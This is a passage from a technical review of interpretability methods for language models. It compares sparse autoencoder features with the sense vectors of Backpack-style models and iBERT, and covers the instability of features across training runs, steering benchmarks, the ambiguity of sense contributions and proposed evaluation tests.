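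Two training runs can also give different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values between runs. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features turned up in both runs. Autoencoders that keep the top *k* features recovered the most features in the artificial test, but they were less stable here than an older type that penalises large scores. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the space rather than as a list of what the model uses.

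Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of the method in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features can also span the same small region of the space in every run, even when the individual features differ. This is reassuring about the autoencoder as a whole, but a user who wants to switch off one particular feature still can't be sure that it would exist in another run. All of this evidence comes from language models' internal vectors. Bouchacourt and Brison repeated their training with different random starts, but the retrieval scores they give for these runs don't show whether the features matched.

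### Edits against simpler methods

On AxBench, a 2025 test of ways to make a language model write about a given concept, simple baselines steered better than autoencoder features. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features were poorly labeled. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", with the feature whose activity best predicted it. They then kept the best 50 matches and tuned the strength of each edit separately. These changes brought steering close to AxBench's score for LoRA, though asking the model to mention the topic still worked better.

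The comparison with LoRA is slightly too favorable, because that score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new tags, which suggests that they were easier. Anyone with labelled examples could also use them to find a direction without an autoencoder. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared directions found with and without an autoencoder for adding a smile or an anime style to generated images. The cosine similarity between the two kinds was close to zero, so an effective edit is poor evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

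For text embeddings, the best controlled comparison is still by Kiepura and colleagues, who found that autoencoder directions improved search no more than random directions did. Bouchacourt and Brison object to an earlier search experiment by Kang and colleagues because it used the relevant documents both to choose which features to strengthen and to score the improvement. ACROS's perfect success rate came from a test with the same flaw.

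### Against built-in senses

The case for autoencoders is mostly practical. Tehenan and colleagues fitted all their dictionaries, for three encoders, in a day and a half on one graphics processor, whereas pretraining iBERT took about 100 hours on four. An autoencoder can also use a much stronger encoder than iBERT, so losing some accuracy matters less. Park and colleagues' large index scored 0.368 on MS MARCO, while the unedited Backpack ranker of Afzali and colleagues scored 0.334. The two setups differ, since the Backpack only reordered passages that BM25 had found, but nothing suggests that exact senses give better search results than approximate features.

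The methods also differ in what a user can edit. An autoencoder feature belongs to a whole text and can represent a topic, such as industrial safety, regardless of which words express it. iBERT's eight sense indices are too few to represent thousands of topics, and each sense vector belongs to one token. A user could therefore change what "Ajax" contributes without affecting texts that lack the word, whereas editing an autoencoder feature might also affect those texts. To remove industrial safety from iBERT's embeddings, however, the user would have to find and edit the senses of every word that suggests it.

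An autoencoder reconstructs an embedding with some error, and that error is as hard to interpret as the original embedding. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) argue that a poor reconstruction may miss important details of what the model does. They reduce the error inside language models by replacing a trained layer with tens of thousands of small sublayers, only a few of which are used for each token. A Backpack or a mean-pooled iBERT doesn't need this repair because its parts add up exactly to the embedding.

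Differences between training runs are also less troubling when the decomposition is exact. Two Backpacks may well learn different senses, but each computes its output from the senses it learned. Two autoencoders trained on the same encoder decompose the same embedding differently, and the encoder uses neither dictionary to compute it.

iBERT's dense baseline would make a fair comparison easy. Someone could train an autoencoder on the baseline's embeddings, find the feature that best matches each of the 40 styles, and remove it. Testing on the same sentences would show whether removing one of the autoencoder's thousands of features eliminates a style more cleanly than removing one of iBERT's eight senses.

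## What an exact decomposition explains and what it leaves open

The sense-vector models differ in how much of the prediction the exact sum covers, and in how their developers tested the edits:

| System | What is exact, given the weights | What follows the sense sum | What was edited | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack language model | Each sense's share of a logit | Dot products with the output embeddings | Sense 10 of profession nouns | A gender direction removed from a Transformer's word embeddings |
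| Sense fine-tuning | The effect of a changed vector on every logit | The same | 5 to 12 sense vectors per example | Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same Backpack; texts where the edit shouldn't apply |
| iBERT with softmax pooling | Each sense's share of the embedding, if the pooling weights are also given | Pooling by vector length, then cosine similarity | One sense index for all tokens | Average change in the other styles; two unrelated senses for one style |
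| Document ranker | The output vector | A two-layer network | Two sense indices, halved | Older rankers; no other senses tried |
| Differential Backpack | Each sense's share of a logit, with negative weights allowed | Dot products with the output embeddings | The most gendered sense of 20 nouns | The same edits in a softmax Backpack; side effects on other words |
| ACROS | The part of a logit that the senses add | Addition to the original hidden state | One sense of one word, multiplied by 1.2 | Random senses; the best hidden-state coordinate |

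Only in the language models built as Backpacks does the sum account for the whole logit.

Of the edits in the table, only the one in ACROS was compared with editing a random sense of the same word. Cruz and Aji also tried choosing senses by vector length, which raised the probability of the human substitutes in 48.4% of cases, about as often as a random choice. In a similar check in their study of verbs, Chen and Kim rescaled every sense of "the" and found that the other senses also affected the choice between singular and plural verbs, though less than sense 5 did.

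### Two ways to remove a word

In the main model of Hewitt and colleagues, 124 million of the 170 million parameters belong to the Transformer that computes the mixing weights. The sum uses these weights but doesn't explain them.

There are two ways to remove a word, and they can give very different results. In the "river bank" example, the logit of "water" is 1.24 higher than that of "loan". We can delete the terms from "river" and keep the weights on "bank", or we can delete "river" from the text and run the model again. Rerunning leaves "bank" as the only token, so all its weights must be 1 and the output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

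| | Logit of "water" | Logit of "loan" | Lead of "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 | −0.24 | 1.24 |
| Terms from "river" deleted, weights fixed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| The word "river" deleted | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With fixed weights, "river" seems responsible for 1.14 of the lead. Deleting the word reduces the lead by only 0.24. The two figures differ because deleting the word also changes the weights on "bank" from α to α′:

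$$o_{\text{full}} - o_{\text{deleted}} = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell^{\text{river}}\, C(\text{river})_\ell \;+\; \sum_\ell \big(\alpha_\ell^{\text{bank}} - \alpha_\ell'^{\,\text{bank}}\big)\, C(\text{bank})_\ell$$

The terms for "river" add 1.14 to the lead, and the changed weights on "bank" take away 0.90.

Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who plans to edit the sense vectors of "river" needs the 1.14, because such an edit leaves the weights alone. Someone who wants to know how much the prediction depended on the word needs the 0.24. (Deleting a word can also leave an odd or ungrammatical text, so replacing it with another word is often a fairer test.)

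The removal test of Skianis and colleagues kept the weights fixed, so it can't measure how much a prediction depended on a word. Measuring both that dependence and the effect with fixed weights takes only two runs of a Backpack, and it would be useful to know how often the two differ as much as they do here.

### What is known about the weights

Chen and Kim studied the weights in isolation. In sentences like "the author laughs and smiles", the weights used to predict the second verb varied little when the subjects were all singular or all plural. Between singular and plural sentences, the weights differed mainly in sense 5 of "the".

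Swapping in plural weights changed the verb in all 20 of these sentences but was less effective elsewhere. In sentences with one clause inside another, plural weights changed the verb in 31 of 240 cases and singular weights in 4. For reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" and "themselves", the numbers were 14 and 1 out of 140. The model also does better on plural sentences without any swap, so a general preference for plural forms could explain part of the difference between plural and singular swaps.

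The results suggest that grammatical number affects the verb partly through the weights and partly through the subject's sense vectors, in proportions that depend on the construction. Chen and Kim point out that their scores don't measure each token's responsibility for a prediction, which would require studying the Transformer that sets the weights. They also warn that even small differences in the weights may have effects that are hard to see, and that the token just before the prediction gets a disproportionate share of the weight.

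They suggest freezing a set of sense vectors and training a new Transformer to weight them. If several Transformers trained this way learned to use sense 5 of "the" for verb agreement, that role would seem to belong to the sense vector. If each used it differently, the role would depend on the Transformer, and a name based on the vector alone would be misleading.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers have had a similar argument about attention weights in ordinary models, in Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) and Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Skianis and colleagues, who cite both papers, say the dispute arises because the path from the weights to the output is neither linear nor unique. They argue that a Backpack's weights instead multiply fixed vectors in a linear sum, "so a weight is a contribution".

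This answers the objection about non-linearity, with the small correction that a sense's contribution is its weight multiplied by the sense vector's score for the predicted word. In the example, sense 0 of "bank" has the largest weight (0.7) but contributes nothing to "water".

The objection about uniqueness still applies. In a model with 16 senses, a text of 50 or more tokens has more free weights than the output has coordinates, so another set of positive weights always gives exactly the same output.

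A defender of the Backpack could say that these other weights are hypothetical, since the model used only one set. That's a good answer if the question is how the model arrived at its output, because the list of contributions correctly records the last step. But the list doesn't explain why the Transformer produced those weights rather than others, which is usually what people want to know when they ask why a model made a prediction.

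### Names come afterwards

Training produces numbered sense vectors. People name them later, using word lists for the Backpack and probes for iBERT. The same evidence often fits several names.

For example, the ten words whose scores sense 2 of "the" lowers most in the Backpack include "sightings", "clashes", "celebrations", "collapses", "massacres" and "sighting". Chen and Kim think that this sense carries information about singular and plural. But these words also describe events, and "sighting", which is singular, fits that description better. Comparing "spoons" with "riot" would help decide, because a sense for plurals should lower the score of "spoons" more, while a sense for events should do the reverse.

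A name based on the sense vectors alone can also miss how the model uses them. Chen and Kim took 500 Wikipedia sentences containing "black" and measured which parts of the context favoured "black" over each of 1,000 common words. They then grouped the words for which the same parts mattered. This put "white" with words like "American", "British" and "European" for sense index 0, and with "Red", "short" and "right" for sense index 1. Grouping the words by their raw sense vectors did not show this difference, because "white" was with "black", "Black" and "White" for both indices. Even the names of the context-based groups are debatable, since Chen and Kim describe the "Red" group as being about colour although it includes "short" and "right".

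A name or explanation suggested by some examples can also fail on others. This happened with the most gendered-looking sense of the Chinese Backpack and with the idea that negative weights mainly suppress wrong meanings. Skianis and colleagues don't claim that people can label every sense.

### Different senses, same predictions

Even a good name describes one particular set of sense vectors, and other sets can give exactly the same predictions. Suppose we add a vector *u* to sense 0 of every word in the vocabulary and subtract it from sense 1 of every word. Because the weights for each sense index add up to one, the two changes cancel:

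$$\sum_j \alpha_{0j}\big(C(x_j)_0 + u\big) + \sum_j \alpha_{1j}\big(C(x_j)_1 - u\big) = \sum_j \alpha_{0j}\,C(x_j)_0 + \sum_j \alpha_{1j}\,C(x_j)_1$$

The weights stay the same too, since the Transformer doesn't take the sense vectors as input. The model therefore gives the same output as before for any text.

The contributions of the senses do change. With *u* = (0, 1), the "river bank" example becomes:

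| | Original senses | Shifted senses |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of sense 0 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.76, 1.24) |
| Contribution of sense 1 | (0, 0.76) | (0, −0.24) |
| Output | (0.76, 1.00) | (0.76, 1.00) |
| Sense 1's share of the logit of "water" | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| After removing sense 1 | "loan" is 1.3 times as likely as "water" | "water" is 5.6 times as likely as "loan" |

Someone who studied the original senses would conclude that sense 1 is the reason the model favours "water", but someone who studied the shifted senses would conclude that sense 1 works against "water". No one could distinguish the two versions by testing the model's predictions.

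In a model with 16 senses, such a shift can add a different vector to each sense index as long as the 16 vectors sum to zero, which leaves 15 × 768 = 11,520 numbers that the predictions don't determine. If the network that generates the senses ends by adding a constant to its output, as such networks usually do, changing that constant can produce any of these shifts. Chen and Kim mention that different senses can push a word's logit in opposite directions and partly cancel out, and they suggest studying how. Some of that cancellation could be a meaningless result of such a shift.

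Zero is a meaningful baseline for a sense vector only if something during training made it one, and the prediction loss doesn't. The effect of setting a sense vector to zero is still a fact about the trained model, because that model has only one set of sense vectors.

### What limits the shift, and what survives it

Some designs restrict this freedom. Skianis and colleagues normalise the sense vectors when the network creates them, which fixes the average and spread of the coordinates. Adding the same *u* to every word's vector would usually break this rule. The rule leaves only one valid version, but it doesn't show that a zero vector in that version means "no contribution". In ACROS, the penalty on similar senses of the same token also favours some versions over others.

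iBERT's softmax pooling limits the shift in another way, because its weights depend on the length of each sense's part. If we treat the "river bank" output as a whole text, the two parts have lengths of 0.80 and 0.76, and pooling with τ = 1 gives them weights of 0.51 and 0.49. After the shift the lengths are 1.45 and 0.24 and the weights 0.77 and 0.23, so the embedding changes. Training for style can therefore favour one version. But iBERT's pretraining doesn't use this pooling, so an arbitrary shift left over from pretraining could affect which senses the pooling favours at first. With mean pooling, nothing in the pooling rule limits the shift.

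No shift changes the differences between words within one sense. Sense 1 of "bank" scores 0.4 higher on "water" than sense 1 of "river" does, whether the two scores are 1 and 0.6 or, after the shift, 0 and −0.4. A shift therefore doesn't affect the contrast that Hewitt and colleagues found between "nurse" and "developer" in sense 10, but it can change how much of sense 10 counts as bias for each word separately.

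The same reasoning separates safe edits from unsafe ones. Adding something to a sense vector has the same effect in every version. The method in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* is safe because it selects vectors by their mixing weights and changes them in directions that depend only on the weights and the predictions. Setting a vector to zero is unsafe because the effect differs between versions. A safer way to neutralise "nurse" would be to replace its sense 10 with sense 10 of "person", because *u* cancels in the difference between the two vectors.

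Cosine similarities, which Afzali and colleagues used to find the gendered senses in their ranker, are not reliable either. If "he" and "she" have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in some sense, their similarity is −1, the most gendered score possible. Adding (0, 2) to both raises it to 0.6. If the opposite change were made to another sense, the unedited ranker would score every passage as before, but the method would probably choose a different sense to turn down. The word-similarity tests of the Backpack's senses have the same weakness. Using distances instead of cosines would avoid it.

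For whole-sense ablations, there is a simple repair. We can subtract from each sense vector the average vector for its sense index, C̄, and collect these averages in a constant:

$$o_i = \sum_\ell \bar C_\ell + \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(C(x_j)_\ell - \bar C_\ell\big)$$

If "river" and "bank" were the whole vocabulary, the average for sense 1 would be (0, 0.8) with the original senses and (0, −0.2) with the shifted ones. In both cases, sense 1's contribution minus the average is (0, −0.04). Almost all of its original contribution of 0.76 would therefore be present in any text. Removing a sense would then mean replacing its vectors with their average. Hewitt and colleagues, Anand and colleagues, and Skianis and colleagues all set senses to zero instead.

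### Tests that would tell a faithful sense from a good story

Training the same model several times would show which senses come from the data and the design, and which from chance. Anand and colleagues trained each sentence encoder five times but published only benchmark averages and their variation. The five runs also seem to share one pretrained model, which would make their senses look more stable than they are. Skianis and colleagues trained some models three times and compared perplexities. Chen and Kim came closest to comparing senses when they found a gendered sense in a second Backpack too. That's encouraging, but they were looking for a gendered sense, so their result isn't evidence about the other senses.

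A proper comparison could match senses by their scores in the sense lenses. Sense numbers are arbitrary and separately trained models use unrelated axes, so matching by number or by coordinates wouldn't work. For a fixed list of input words and output words, each sense index gives a table of scores. Subtracting the average over input words removes any shift that is the same for every input word, and subtracting the average over output words removes changes that affect all logits equally. Researchers could then pair up the most similar tables from two runs, and repeat the matching with the input words shuffled to see how much similarity arises by chance. If agreement were poor, each model's sums would still be correct, but a name like "the emoji sense" would apply to only one trained model, and users would have to relabel the senses after every retraining.

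Sense names also need to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose them. Anand and colleagues named iBERT's senses using 40 styles, then measured how removing senses affected those same styles. They could instead have fixed the names, predicted which styles in the older, human-written STEL sentences each removal would affect, and then run the test. Giving some of the people who make these predictions shuffled names would show whether the names help.

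A fair comparison between edits to sense vectors and edits to dense models also requires adjusting both until they have the same effect on the target, then comparing their side effects. Cruz and Aji instead matched the sizes of the two edits, which made their sense edits look more precise than they would have if the effects on the target were equal. For iBERT, a fair comparison would adjust the strength of a LEACE edit to the dense baseline until it weakens the style as much as removing a sense from iBERT does.

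The most useful evidence would come from tasks. Cruz and Aji describe their steering results as diagnostic evidence, not as a ready-to-use editing system. For iBERT, researchers could test the so far untested idea of removing a sense to stop a classifier from relying on sarcasm. They could train a classifier to detect complaints on data in which most complaints are sarcastic, then test it on sincere complaints and sarcastic praise. If sense 2 encodes "affect and expressive tone", removing it before training should improve accuracy on the new texts more than removing any of the other seven senses, without reducing accuracy on ordinary complaints.
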